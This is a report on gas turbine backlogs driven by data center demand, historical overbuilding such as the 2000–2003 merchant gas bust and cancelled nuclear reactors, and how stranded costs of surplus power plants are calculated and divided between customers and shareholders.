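Siemens Energy booked 15 GW of gas turbines in its latest quarter and shipped 6 GW, according to Jaffe (2026) in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. Jaffe gives Mitsubishi's backlog as 35 GW in one place and 32 GW in another, up from 23 GW in 2025.

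| Maker | Under contract | Output per year | Years of work | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | 20 GW | 5.8 | 24 GW a year in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15–16 GW | 4.3–4.6 | Capacity for another 15 medium-sized turbines |
| Mitsubishi | 32–35 GW | No figure | Unknown | Twice the 2024 level |

The years of work are calculated by dividing contracted gigawatts by current output, so they overstate the wait at a company that is expanding. GE Vernova would need 3.9 years to build 116 GW at its planned rate of 30 GW a year, but it will reach that rate gradually. If output rises steadily between its targets, the company will ship about 10 GW in the second half of 2026 and 22, 24, 27 and 30 GW in the next four years, for a total of 113 GW. The last of the 116 GW would then ship early in 2031, which agrees with chief executive Scott Strazik's statement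 in July that the company had signed agreements into that year.

If GE Vernova built its firm orders first, it would finish all 53 GW before the end of 2028. Its production after that would depend on reservations, which customers can cancel by forfeiting their deposits, and on orders it has yet to sign.

### The slowdown of late 2026

Strazik told investors on October 28, 2026 that turbine orders and slot reservations had slowed, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (2026). GE Vernova signed agreements for 52 GW in the first nine months of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), which relays an article by Datacenter Dynamics. MarketBeat (2026) gives 21 GW for the first quarter. Subtracting that and the second quarter's 20 GW leaves about 11 GW for the third quarter, roughly half as much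 as in each of the first two.

The AI sell-off cannot have caused that drop, since the quarter ended a week before investors began selling. The 11 GW is also close to the 12 GW that GE Vernova signed in the same quarter of 2025, so the three quarters in between, at 20 GW or more each, may have been unusually high. Signings may have fallen because the company has few early delivery slots left to sell, and a buyer who needs power in 2028 has little use for a turbine that arrives in 2031. Weaker demand seems a less likely cause, because it would normally lower prices, and ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025.

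The company raised its year-end target for capacity under contract from at least 125 GW to at least 130 GW. To reach it, after allowing for shipments, the company would need to sign roughly 12 GW in the fourth quarter. Those signings will be the first good evidence of how turbine buyers reacted to the sell-off.

GE Vernova's orders and backlog showed no slowdown in dollar terms. Phillips (2026), in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, reported that third-quarter orders almost doubled from a year earlier to $29.3 billion and that the backlog reached $197 billion. Both totals include wind turbines and grid equipment, and $93 billion of the backlog is for servicing machines. The company adds a reservation to its backlog only when the buyer turns it into a firm order, so orders and backlog can keep rising for a year or more after customers stop making new reservations.

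### How much of the queue depends on data centers

As of mid-2026, data centers account for about 20 percent of the gigawatts GE Vernova has under contract, or about 23 GW. Utilities and other traditional customers account for the other 93 GW. The queue includes about 100 customers in 26 countries. If every data center buyer withdrew and nobody replaced them, the company would still have 4.6 years of work at its current output.

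The 20 percent figure probably understates how much the makers depend on AI. In April, Strazik described it as covering turbines "explicitly supporting data centers", according to MarketBeat. A utility that orders turbines because it expects a data center in its territory would presumably count as a traditional customer. Nobody has published a figure for these indirect purchases.

Data center developers also tend to want different machines, and many buy aeroderivatives, small turbines based on aircraft engines, to power a site until a larger plant or grid connection is ready. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivatives and 52 of the larger heavy-duty turbines. But more than half of its contracted gigawatts are for its largest model, which owners usually run around the clock. A fall in data center demand might therefore affect aeroderivatives first.

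Other buyers could fill some of the gap. Christian Bruch, the chief executive of Siemens Energy, said in August that buyers for other uses had put off their decisions because so much capacity was going to data centers and to the United States. Some would probably return if slots became available sooner.

### Why the makers expand cautiously

In October 2025, Strazik saw no justification yet for raising output beyond 20 GW a year, Utility Dive reported. By December he was working on another 4 GW, half from a factory in Belfort, France, and half from Greenville, South Carolina. In Greenville, the company was installing about 400 machines over two years and adding weekend shifts. In July 2026 he set a goal of 30 GW in 2030, which he planned to reach inside the existing factories, with customers' down payments covering the cost.

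Turbine factories, like power plants, can outlast the boom that justified them. In 2017, Siemens estimated that manufacturers worldwide could make about 400 large gas turbines a year, while demand was heading for about 110. Siemens announced 6,900 job cuts that November. A few weeks later General Electric, which then owned the business that became GE Vernova, announced 12,000 in its power division. General Electric had bought the power business of the French company Alstom two years before, and in 2018 it wrote off about $22 billion of the division's value.

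That experience helps explain why Strazik would not commit beyond 2031. In July, he expected the company to have sold more than half of its 2031 production by the end of 2026, but said it needed "more time" before announcing when it would sell slots for 2032. Moses Sutton, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, told Utility Dive that the expansion to 30 GW would depend on firm future orders. Mitsubishi's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, was similarly cautious, saying that doubling capacity did not mean the company wanted to book twice as many orders immediately.

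Scarcity is also profitable, because it lets the makers raise prices and collect deposits early. GE Vernova's free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 was $5.1 billion. Changes in working capital, mainly down payments from customers, contributed $6.4 billion, so free cash flow would have been negative without them. In October the company raised its cash flow forecast for the year to between $16 billion and $17 billion and doubled its share buyback program to $20 billion. If signings keep falling, new deposits will shrink while the company still has to build the turbines earlier customers have partly paid for, so its cash flow could weaken well before its factories run short of work.

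### The merchant gas boom of 2000 to 2003

Turbine makers had a similar queue in 2000. Many American states had opened power generation to competition in the late 1990s, and wholesale prices had jumped, most sharply in California. Merchant generators such as Calpine, Mirant and NRG Energy promised investors rapid growth. Their share prices rose, which let them sell new shares and borrow on good terms to buy more turbines. Calpine announced a goal of 70 GW of plants by 2005 and ordered turbines in bulk before it had a site ready for each one.

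Funding stopped within about a year. Power prices in California fell in the middle of 2001, and Enron, the largest energy trader, filed for bankruptcy that December. Within weeks, the rating agency Moody's cut Calpine and Mirant to junk. Calpine's shares fell from above $50 in the spring of 2001 to about $3 at the end of 2002. NRG lost its investment-grade rating in July 2002 and could not post the more than $1 billion in collateral that its contracts then required. All three companies had plants under construction and needed new loans to finish them.

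Buyers then cancelled turbines, postponed them or sold them to other companies, often at a discount, and some machines spent years in storage. This makes a reliable national total hard to establish, but company accounts show the scale. Calpine recorded a loss of about $400 million in 2002 on equipment it had cancelled or no longer needed. General Electric collected several hundred million dollars in cancellation fees that year. Its deliveries of heavy-duty turbines fell from more than 300 in 2002 to about 175 in 2003 and about 120 in 2004.

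The fees did not save the buyers from bankruptcy:

| Company | Filed for bankruptcy | Emerged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRG Energy | May 2003 | December 2003 | Its parent, the utility company Xcel Energy, gave up ownership and agreed to pay up to $752 million in a settlement |
| Mirant | July 2003 | January 2006 | Creditors received most of the new shares |
| Calpine | December 2005 | January 2008 | Creditors became the main owners; Constellation agreed to buy the company in 2025 |

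Most of the plants already under construction opened anyway. American companies added roughly 200 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2005, including nearly 60 GW in 2002, a year after the merchants' shares had peaked. For several years this was far too much, and combined-cycle gas plants ran at an average of only 35 percent of capacity in 2005, according to the federal Energy Information Administration. The average rose to 56 percent by 2015, largely because shale drilling had made gas cheap enough to displace coal, a change that nobody planning a plant in 2000 could have counted on.

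Union Power Station, a plant from the boom with about 2 GW of capacity, opened in Arkansas in 2003 as a joint venture between the developer Panda Energy and TECO Energy, a Florida utility company. The market was so weak that the owners surrendered the plant to their lenders in 2005 and lost their investment. In 2016 Entergy bought it for about $950 million, or $480 per kilowatt, so its customers got a working plant for well below the cost of building a new one.

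### How far the comparison holds today

The neoclouds of 2026, like the merchant power companies of 2001, depend on investors to fund their growth. CoreWeave and Calpine both promised rapid growth and spent far more than they earned. If several developers of this kind lost their financing at the same time, they would give up turbine slots at the same time. Construction could also lag behind investors' mood again, possibly for longer than before. In 2002 the industry was finishing plants it had ordered two or three years earlier, whereas a turbine reserved now may arrive in 2031.

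A longer queue can also protect the power system. Someone who reserved a turbine for 2031 has several years to withdraw before the maker starts work on it, which also gives the maker time to find another buyer. In 2001, by contrast, many turbines were already on their way to construction sites, and stopping would have wasted most of the money already spent.

Turbine buyers have also changed since 2000, when merchant generators, many of them dependent on outside money, placed a large share of the American orders. About 80 percent of GE Vernova's queue now belongs to traditional customers around the world. A regulated utility is much less likely than Calpine to go bankrupt over a surplus plant, because it can ask its regulator to let it recover the cost from customers. This makes a wave of cancellations less likely, but it also makes utilities more likely to finish plants that aren't needed.

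Demand is more concentrated than it was in 2001. Electricity use barely fell after that year's recession, and the merchants' main mistake was building too many plants. This time, a fall in AI investment could remove part of the demand. But the turbine makers' restraint limits how much surplus can build up, and American coal plants are closing as new gas plants open.

A surplus plant would also lose more money now. The merchants typically paid about $500 to $700 per kilowatt for a combined-cycle plant, perhaps $900 to $1,250 in today's money, while the Maidsville plant will cost about $2,070. If its owners had to sell it at the bottom of a market like that of 2005, they could lose much more than the owners of Union did.

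## How stranded cost arises and how to calculate it

The first owners of Union Power Station lost their investment because, by 2005, the plant was worth less than they owed on it. A regulated utility can end up with a similar plant if it loses the customer that justified building it. The part of the cost that the plant can no longer earn back is called a stranded cost.

*From Streetcars to Solar Panels*, a history of American policy on stranded costs, lists seven causes, from automobiles replacing streetcars to households installing solar panels. One is a reasonable demand forecast that turns out to be wrong. The article defines stranded cost as an asset's book value minus its market value. Book value is the part of the investment that customers have not yet repaid. Suppose a utility spends $90 million on an asset with a 30-year life. After ten years, customers have repaid $30 million, so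 the book value is $60 million. If the asset would sell for only $45 million, the stranded cost is $15 million.

A data center may also owe the utility money when it leaves, so the calculation needs another term:

**stranded cost = undepreciated balance − present value of what the asset can still earn − present value of what the departing customer pays**

Present value is what future money is worth today. At a rate of 7.5 percent, a payment of $107.5 million due in a year has a present value of $100 million.

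The formula leaves out the profit that shareholders expected to earn from the customer in later years. A utility that gets its money back can invest it elsewhere at a profit, so paying for the lost profit too would compensate shareholders twice. The result is negative when an asset is worth more than customers still owe on it. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Stranded Costs* calls this gain a stranded margin. A utility that finished a gas plant before turbine prices rose may well have one today.

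### One plant and three outcomes

Suppose a utility builds a 1 GW gas plant for one data center at a cost of $2.4 billion, somewhat more per kilowatt than the Maidsville plant. Customers repay the cost in equal parts over 30 years, and the utility earns 7.5 percent on the balance. After five years the data center leaves. Customers have repaid $400 million, so $2.0 billion remains. The next year's cost is $230 million, which is $150 million in return plus $80 million in depreciation.

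The utility can offer the spare capacity to other buyers. Capacity prices are usually quoted in dollars per megawatt-day, the payment for keeping one megawatt available for one day. At $200 per megawatt-day, the plant's 1,000 MW brings in $73 million a year and leaves a gap of $157 million.

If the contract also requires the data center to keep paying 60 percent of the plant's cost, it owes $138 million that year, and the gap shrinks to $19 million. (Starting in 2027, Dominion will require large customers to pay for at least 60 percent of their contracted generation, according to Utility Dive.) But if the data center's owner is bankrupt and the capacity price has fallen to $50, resale brings in $18 million, and the gap is about $212 million.

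| What happens | Resale, next year | Customer pays | Gap | Gap per customer, for a million customers | Stranded cost over the plant's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity resold at $200 | $73 million | Nothing | $157 million | $157 | $1.19 billion |
| Capacity resold at $200, with a 60 percent minimum payment | $73 million | $138 million | $19 million | $19 | $0.34 billion |
| Customer bankrupt, capacity resold at $50 | $18 million | Nothing | $212 million | $212 | $1.80 billion |

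The last column applies the formula to the plant's remaining 25 years, assuming a constant resale price and a contract with ten years left when the data center departed. The minimum payment nearly closes the gap in the first year, but it stops when the contract ends, 15 years before the plant's costs do, so a stranded cost of $0.34 billion remains.

All of these figures exclude energy profits, the money the plant could make by selling electricity for more than its fuel costs. If it ran for 5,000 hours a year at a margin of $10 per megawatt-hour, it would earn $50 million, and the $157 million gap would fall to $107 million. The figures also exclude staff and upkeep costs, which would widen the gap.

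A constant resale price is the least realistic assumption. The capacity price in PJM's region rose 9.3-fold in one year, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The plant would need an average capacity price of about $490 for 25 years to recover the whole $2.0 billion from capacity sales alone.

Federal regulators start from the customer instead of the plant. Their 1996 formula for wholesale customers takes the yearly revenue the utility expected from the customer, subtracts the market value of the power the customer no longer buys, and multiplies the result by the number of years the utility could reasonably have expected to keep the customer. If that period is the ten years left on the data center's contract, and there is no minimum payment, the formula gives a present value of about $0.92 billion, compared with $1.19 billion over the plant's whole life. Regulators who agree on the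 market price can therefore still reach different totals. Basheda, Chodorow and colleagues (1998), in *The FERC, Stranded Cost Recovery, and Municipalization*, also found the formula inaccurate when a city takes over part of a utility's service area.

### Wrong-way risk

A utility that loses a data center can recover money from the departing customer or by reselling the capacity. A slump in AI investment could reduce both recoveries at once, by bankrupting the data center's owner and by lowering the price of capacity as other developers cancel projects. Traders call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the other party to a contract is most likely to default when its default would cost the most.

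Suppose that in any year there is a 10 percent chance that the data center's owner fails, and a 10 percent chance that the capacity price is $50 instead of $200. The owner pays the plant's full cost unless it fails. If the two events are independent, they coincide in 1 percent of years, and the average gap is $16 million a year. If one slump causes both, they coincide in 10 percent of years, and the average gap rises to $21 million. The average rises by less than a third, but the $212 million loss becomes ten times as likely.

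Lenders face a similar risk. Woods (2026) points out in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Who Gets the Bill?* that some of the debt behind the boom is secured on assets whose value depends on continued demand for AI computing. A lender that seized a data center during a slump would have to find a tenant in the same poor market as the utility.

How far the plant's value would fall depends on who else could use it. Advait Arun told Utility Dive that a crash could leave connections for hundreds of megawatts unused, with nothing else to "take up that space". McKinsey is more optimistic, because plants built for AI could replace the 50 to 75 GW of coal and other old plants that could retire by 2030.

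The two views partly concern different assets. A power plant can sell to anyone the grid can reach, so McKinsey's argument works well for plants in regions where old ones are closing. It works less well for a substation or line that ends at an empty campus. The lines a region needs depend on which data centers are built, so *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty* (2026) treats each one as a separate project that may or may not be built. London Economics International (2025), in a study for an environmental law group, noted that the same forecast error does more damage when the customer is very large.

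The utility could try to insure itself against the customer's default. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, proposed that regulators make developers guarantee their payments with bonds or insurance, so that the market would price the risk. In the example, the minimum payments over the ten remaining years have a present value of about $0.85 billion. Insuring that sum at the nearly 1,100 basis points that investors paid to insure CoreWeave's debt in mid-October would cost about $93 million in the first year, two-thirds of that year's minimum payment. The cost would be far lower for a customer as creditworthy as Microsoft.

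### When the contract ends on schedule

A utility can be left with a stranded cost even if the customer pays every bill, because the contract is shorter than the life of most of the assets behind a data center. The table uses typical American accounting lives and assumes that owners write off each asset in equal yearly amounts.

| Asset or agreement | Typical life | Cost not yet recovered after 15 years |
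|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 5–6 years | None of the original cost; the owner has already had to replace them at least twice |
| Data center's power contract | 10–15 years | Does not apply |
| Data center building | 25–40 years | 40–63 percent |
| Gas plant | 30 years | 50 percent |
| Transmission line | 40–60 years | 63–75 percent |

In the example, a 15-year contract that ends on schedule leaves $1.2 billion of the plant's cost unrecovered. The plant costs $170 million in the following year, and resale at $200 per megawatt-day covers only $73 million. Resale at that price over the plant's last 15 years has a present value of $0.64 billion, so the stranded cost is $0.56 billion. The data center might renew its contract, however, or another customer might replace it.

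The utility could avoid this by recovering the whole cost during the contract. Depreciation would be $160 million a year instead of $80 million, and the data center would pay $340 million in the first year instead of $260 million, or 31 percent more. When the contract ended, the other customers would have a paid-off plant with 15 years of life left. Faster recovery would also leave less unrecovered cost if the data center closed early, for instance when its chips needed replacing around year 6 or 12.

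### The value of waiting

Before construction starts, the utility can still wait, and being able to decide later has value. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that the usual rule, to invest when the expected benefits exceed the cost, ignores this value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, which became the standard account.

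*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected gain of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected gain is worth $386 today. Waiting is better because the firm avoids building a factory that would lose money if the price fell.

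The result depends on the firm being unable to get its money back after investing and being able to invest later. A firm that waits gives up a year of sales, so in Pindyck's example, a factory that cost less than $642 would be worth building at once. In related work, Pindyck showed that even moderate uncertainty makes a firm's best capacity much smaller than it would be if the firm could reverse its investment. A utility has less freedom to stay small and cannot wait indefinitely, because it has a legal duty to serve its customers.

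The same calculation works for the $2.4 billion gas plant. Suppose it would be worth $3.4 billion if the data center's demand arrives, which is 60 percent likely, and $1.0 billion otherwise:

- **Build now.** The expected value is $2.44 billion, so the gain is $0.04 billion.
- **Wait a year and build only if the demand arrives.** There is a 60 percent chance of gaining $1.0 billion. That is $0.6 billion on average, or about $0.56 billion today at 7.5 percent.

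Waiting is worth about $0.52 billion more than building now, before counting the cost of delay, because it removes a 40 percent chance of losing $1.4 billion. Building now would be the better choice only if the demand were more than about 95 percent likely. If a year's delay cost $0.3 billion whenever the demand arrived, that threshold would drop to 80 percent.

A 60 percent chance is probably too high for a project without a contract. In Ohio, 43 percent of the capacity in paid studies led to contracts. Kunkel and Wamsted (2025), in *Risk of AI-driven, overbuilt infrastructure is real*, cite testimony by the staff of Georgia's regulator that Georgia Power removed 5,445 of 12,135 MW of projected data center growth from its estimates within 18 months. The testimony also suggests that a utility can learn a lot in that time, which makes waiting valuable.

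The example assumes that the utility will know for certain after a year. In practice it will still be unsure about some things, which makes waiting a single year less valuable, but it can decide again every year, which makes waiting more valuable. The research review *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) lists a related safeguard, tying a data center's grid connection to project milestones.

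Utilities have less reason to wait than the calculation implies, because the $0.52 billion benefit of waiting goes to whoever would bear the loss on an unneeded plant. If regulators let the utility recover the cost from customers, its shareholders gain little by waiting and give up a year of profit on a larger rate base.

### The cost of building too little

Planners have tried for decades to weigh the cost of having too many power plants against the cost of having too few. EPRI Journal (1978) described an "over and under capacity" model that counted both consumers' electricity bills and what outages cost them. In 1980 the federal auditors of the GAO warned that customers risked significant losses if plants supplied substantially more or less power than they needed. The National Regulatory Research Institute (1984) reported that many utilities had far too much capacity and recommended, as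 an ideal, adding capacity until the cost of adding more outweighed the benefit. Planners could use such models to estimate the cost of either error, but they still had to supply a demand forecast.

For data centers, the most common cost of too little capacity is a late connection. If a technology company finishes a $20 billion data center, roughly the average cost of Meta's two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and then waits a year for power, financing the idle site at 6 percent costs $1.2 billion. In the plant example, building immediately is justified if a delay would cost at least about $0.93 billion in the cases where the demand arrives, and this delay would cost more than that.

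But the technology company would bear the cost of the delay, while the utility's other customers could bear the loss on an unneeded plant. The company could promise to cover the $1.4 billion loss if its demand never came. That promise would cost it $0.56 billion on average, less than the $0.72 billion it would expect to lose from a year's delay. A company that refuses to make this promise may doubt its own plans, or expect the utility to build the plant anyway.

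A wider shortage raises prices for everyone. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models this for Texas, starting with 63 GW of supply and demand and an average wholesale price of $30 per megawatt-hour. Data center demand then grows by 6 GW a year and other demand by 3 percent a year. If nobody added supply, the price would double to $60 in ten years. On the original 63 GW, that increase would cost buyers $16.6 billion a year. Much of this would be a transfer from customers to power plant owners, but the economy would also lose the output of businesses that closed or moved away.

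If supply grew quickly enough, prices fell, which helps customers but hurts anyone who has just built a plant. The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations in which plants opened at about the recent rate and data centers arrived at random. The average price in 2031 was $33.43, with a standard deviation of $5.87, and in some runs the price ended below $30. The same rate of building can therefore be too fast or too slow, depending on which data centers arrive and when.

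Crosier and colleagues then let an investor choose how much to build. The investor stopped building while demand was still growing, because each new plant lowered the price its existing plants earned. This effect is probably weaker in the real Texas market, since the model has a single investor that owns all the supply. A newcomer would have no existing plants to lose revenue on.

Occasional power shortages can cost less than the capacity needed to prevent them. An older Brattle study of Texas estimated that with 11.5 percent more capacity than expected peak demand, the grid would have to cut power to customers about once every three years, with an average cut of 1,600 MW lasting 2.6 hours. If customers valued the lost electricity at $10,000 per megawatt-hour, each event would cost about $42 million, or $14 million a year. At the price of the example plant, 1,600 MW of new capacity would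 cost $416 million in its first year. Brattle estimated that the economically best margin was more than one percentage point below 11.5 percent.

Averages like these can hide disasters, so a planner who counts only typical shortages would miss most of the harm. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas grid operator cut off as much as 20 GW of demand, some homes had no power for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. Frozen equipment and failures in the gas supply caused the blackouts, so more plants of the same kind might not have prevented them.

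McKinsey considers a shortage the greater near-term risk. It starts with about 40 GW of spare capacity that can run on demand and 100 GW of committed new plants, then subtracts 50 to 75 GW of retirements and 120 GW of data center demand growth. That leaves the country 30 to 55 GW short in 2030. The result depends on the growth figure, which could be too high if power, permits or financing run short.

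RMI's *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* (2026) estimates the cost of building too much. RMI, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, modeled a mid-sized Midwestern utility. If the utility plans for high demand, its fixed generation costs are $3.0 billion to $3.2 billion a year, compared with $2.2 billion if it correctly plans for low demand. When the extra demand does not arrive and all customers share the cost, an average household pays $94 to $118 more a year. RMI left out the cost of building too little because its type of model represents those risks poorly, so its results cannot show which error is worse.

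In RMI's results, the cheapest plans included at least 696 MW of gas, 4,341 MW of solar and 327 MW of batteries by 2030, whether or not the data centers came. The utility could build that much now and wait for signed contracts before ordering more gas plants.

Waiting would cost even less if data centers used less electricity when power is scarcest. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) argues that planners risk stranded investment when they treat data center demand as fixed, because flexible sites need less new capacity. But McKinsey notes that data centers have shown little willingness to cut back, partly because the computing is worth far more than the electricity. They may become more willing if the alternative is to wait several years for a connection.

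## Who pays for plants and lines that are no longer needed

When a power plant loses the customer that justified it, somebody has to bear its stranded cost. At a regulated utility, the state commission decides how much of that cost falls on the remaining customers and how much on the shareholders. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes the same decision for most transmission lines.

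### How a commission can divide the loss

A commission can let the utility collect the whole cost from customers and keep earning a return on the unpaid part. It can let the utility collect the cost without a return, or refuse to let it collect anything. Suppose a utility has $1 billion left to recover on a plant nobody needs, and would recover it over ten years. At a return of 7.5 percent, the choices work out as follows, before taxes:

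| Commission's decision | Customers pay in the first year | Customers pay over ten years | Present value of those payments | Shareholders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | $175 million | $1,413 million | $1,000 million | None |
| Recovery without a return | $100 million | $1,000 million | $686 million | $314 million |
| No recovery | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $1,000 million |

Under the middle choice, the utility recovers all of its money over up to ten years but earns no return on it while it waits. If recovery took 20 years, the loss would rise to $490 million. Lenders still expect their interest, so the loss falls on shareholders. If shareholders had put up half of the $1 billion, they would lose more than half of their investment even with ten-year recovery.

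### Prudence and the "used and useful" test

Commissions rely mainly on two tests to choose among these outcomes. Under the prudence test, they judge a decision by what the utility's managers knew, or should have known, at the time, so a decision based on a sensible demand forecast passes even if the forecast proves wrong. Under the "used and useful" test, customers pay only for property that is serving them now, however sensible the original decision was.

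Regulators also judge the prudence of decisions made after construction starts. If the data center behind the Maidsville gas plant in West Virginia withdrew at the end of 2028 and the utilities kept building, the commission could later ask whether a careful manager would have stopped rather than spend the roughly $1.2 billion planned for the next two years. It would find the original decision to build much harder to fault, because it had approved the plant.

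The two tests led to opposite results for the same reactors in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1989. Two Pennsylvania utilities, Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power, joined a venture in 1967 to build seven nuclear reactors. The partners cancelled four of them in 1980, after the Arab oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island had changed the outlook for electricity demand and nuclear power. Duquesne had spent $34.7 million on the four and Pennsylvania Power $9.6 million. The state commission investigated, found the decisions prudent at every stage, and let both companies recover the money over ten years.

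But in 1982 Pennsylvania's legislature had barred utilities from charging customers for a generating plant until it was "used and useful." The state's highest court ruled that the law covered cancelled plants, which would never be used. The utilities argued that the state was taking their property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids.

The Supreme Court sided with the state, because the Constitution protects a utility from an unreasonable overall result but does not guarantee that it will recover each investment. Duquesne could still earn 11.64 percent on a rate base of nearly $1.8 billion, and losing the reactor money cut its yearly revenue by only 0.4 percent. The commission could have reached the same result by letting Duquesne recover the money and setting a slightly lower return.

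States may therefore choose either test. But the justices warned that arbitrarily switching between them would raise serious constitutional questions if it left investors with the losses on bad investments and denied them the gains on good ones. Also, nobody had argued that the lower rates endangered the two companies' finances, and a utility that lost $2 billion on a surplus gas plant might well be able to argue that.

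Legislatures can also change their minds. In 1985, before the Supreme Court ruled, Pennsylvania passed another law that let the commission allow recovery of prudent spending on cancelled plants, but it came too late for Duquesne.

A plant can also pass the second test and fail the first. Pacific Gas & Electric's Diablo Canyon reactors in California were already running when the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported on a settlement over their cost. The dispute was over cost overruns, and a state lawyer expected the company to recover only about $3.5 billion of the $5.5 billion it had spent.

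A surplus gas plant would probably fall between these cases, since it would work but some of its capacity would not be needed. Pennsylvania's commission once dealt with a plant like that by removing the excess part from the rate base, so the company earned no return on it but could still collect depreciation and operating costs.

### Who paid for the cancelled reactors

American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year for decades before 1973, doubling every ten years. From 1973 to 1982 it grew by only about 2 percent a year. A utility with 5,000 MW of demand that planned for 7 percent growth would have expected to need about 9,800 MW after ten years. At 2 percent it would have needed about 6,100 MW. The difference is more than the output of three large reactors, and in the 1970s a reactor took about ten years to plan and build.

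By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). The cancelled reactors made up 45 percent of all the nuclear capacity utilities had ordered, and utilities had spent about $10 billion on them. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half of the cancellations, and trouble raising money contributed to 44. A utility short of cash could drop a reactor more easily once its demand forecast had fallen.

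The report covers how commissions treated 21 of the larger cancellations. In 16 of them, at least one commission allowed partial recovery, usually repayment without a return and most often over ten years. New York's commission consistently allowed full recovery. Ohio's highest court overturned a partial recovery because state law did not count an abandoned project as a cost of service. Federal regulators let the owners of Tyrone 1, a Wisconsin reactor, pass on its cost through wholesale rates, but the Minnesota and North Dakota commissions at first refused to let customers be charged for it.

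The researchers also estimated how the most common treatment divided the loss on a typical cancelled reactor. Their middle estimates are:

| Years of recovery | Investors | Customers | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 10 | 28% | 30% | 43% |
| 20 | 38% | 6% | 56% |

Taxpayers paid so much because a utility could deduct the whole loss from its taxable income in the year it cancelled the plant. The federal tax rate on corporate profits was 46 percent then and is 21 percent now, so taxpayers would now bear a smaller share and customers and investors a larger one. Customers' shares look low when costs are recovered over a long period, partly because the calculation credits customers with lower rates during construction. Even so, the researchers concluded that customers and taxpayers, who had little control over the plans, had paid the great majority of the cost.

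Investors in Public Service Company of New Hampshire lost far more. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 1988 after borrowing heavily for the Seabrook reactors. State law barred it from charging customers for a plant that was not yet running, and the completed reactor was still waiting for its license.

### The default of the Washington Public Power Supply System

Publicly owned utilities were responsible for only six of the 100 cancelled reactors but $4.2 billion of the $10 billion. They have no shareholders, so the Energy Information Administration assumed that customers would have to repay everything unless the utility defaulted on its bonds, as one did that summer.

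In the 1970s, the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in Washington State, set out to build five reactors because its planners expected demand in the Northwest to keep growing quickly. Costs rose several times over, demand growth slowed, and in January 1982 the group cancelled reactors 4 and 5. It had sold $2.25 billion in bonds to pay for them. Eighty-eight utilities, mostly cities, public utility districts and cooperatives, had promised to repay the bonds even if the reactors never ran, in exchange for a share of the output.

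In June 1983 Washington's highest court ruled that the state's cities and public utility districts had never had legal authority to make that promise. The group defaulted weeks later, then the largest municipal bond default in American history. Bondholders recovered part of their money, including about $750 million from lawsuits against the parties involved in the bond sales.

The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power across the Northwest, had backed the debt on the first three reactors. Only one of them opened, and Bonneville's customers paid for the other two. Pacific Power & Light, an investor-owned utility, held a share of reactor 5, and regulators in Oregon and Wyoming refused to let it recover its investment from customers.

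The 88 utilities' promise resembles the minimum payments that data centers now agree to. In Washington, the buyers could pay, but the courts released them from their contracts. With a data center, the more likely problem is that the owner signs a valid contract and then runs out of money.

### The V.C. Summer reactors

South Carolina Electric & Gas, an investor-owned utility, and the state-owned Santee Cooper began building two reactors at the V.C. Summer site in 2013. The utilities abandoned the reactors in July 2017 after spending $9 billion. Cost overruns, delays and Westinghouse's bankruptcy did more to end the project than any fall in demand. Federal courts later convicted several executives of fraud.

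A 2007 state law let the investor-owned utility charge customers for the cost of financing the reactors during construction, and the utility raised rates nine times to do so. Dominion bought the utility's parent company in 2019. Dominion's roughly 800,000 customers in the state are still repaying $2.3 billion, which adds just over $8 a month to the average household's bill, Holdman reported in *Here’s how much SC is still paying for failed nuclear project*. The charge is not listed separately on the bill and will continue until about 2039.

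Santee Cooper's share of the debt was $3.6 billion. Much of its power goes to cooperatives, whose members cover about 70 percent of that cost, according to News From The States. Customers sued, and in 2020 a judge approved a $520 million settlement, according to Nuclear News' *Santee Cooper, Dominion agree to pay $520 million in Summer suit* (2020). Santee Cooper also agreed to freeze its rates, but after the freeze ended it raised them by 15 percent in 2025, with further increases for 2026 and 2027. Those increases include $550 million in costs tied to the settlement, according to Octus' *AI Load Demand Is Here*. When a utility has no shareholders, customers who win a refund can end up paying for much of it through their rates.

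Demand from data centers may now help recover part of the investment. In late 2025 Santee Cooper chose the investment company Brookfield to finish the reactors at its own risk and sell the power, perhaps to data centers, according to *South Carolina's state utility says private firm set to restart abandoned* (Collins, 2025). The deal could erase all but $1 billion of Santee Cooper's debt for the project. Brookfield had until June 26, 2026 to judge whether the project was feasible, and a final decision was due 18 to 24 months later, according to the American Nuclear Society's *V.C. Summer update* (2025).

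Dominion and Santee Cooper are also building together again. In June 2026 South Carolina's commission approved their $5 billion gas project at Canadys and rejected the Sierra Club's request to cap its cost (Howland, 2026, *Dominion Energy, Santee Cooper receive state approval for $5B gas project*). Without a cap, the utilities can ask customers to pay for any prudent overrun.

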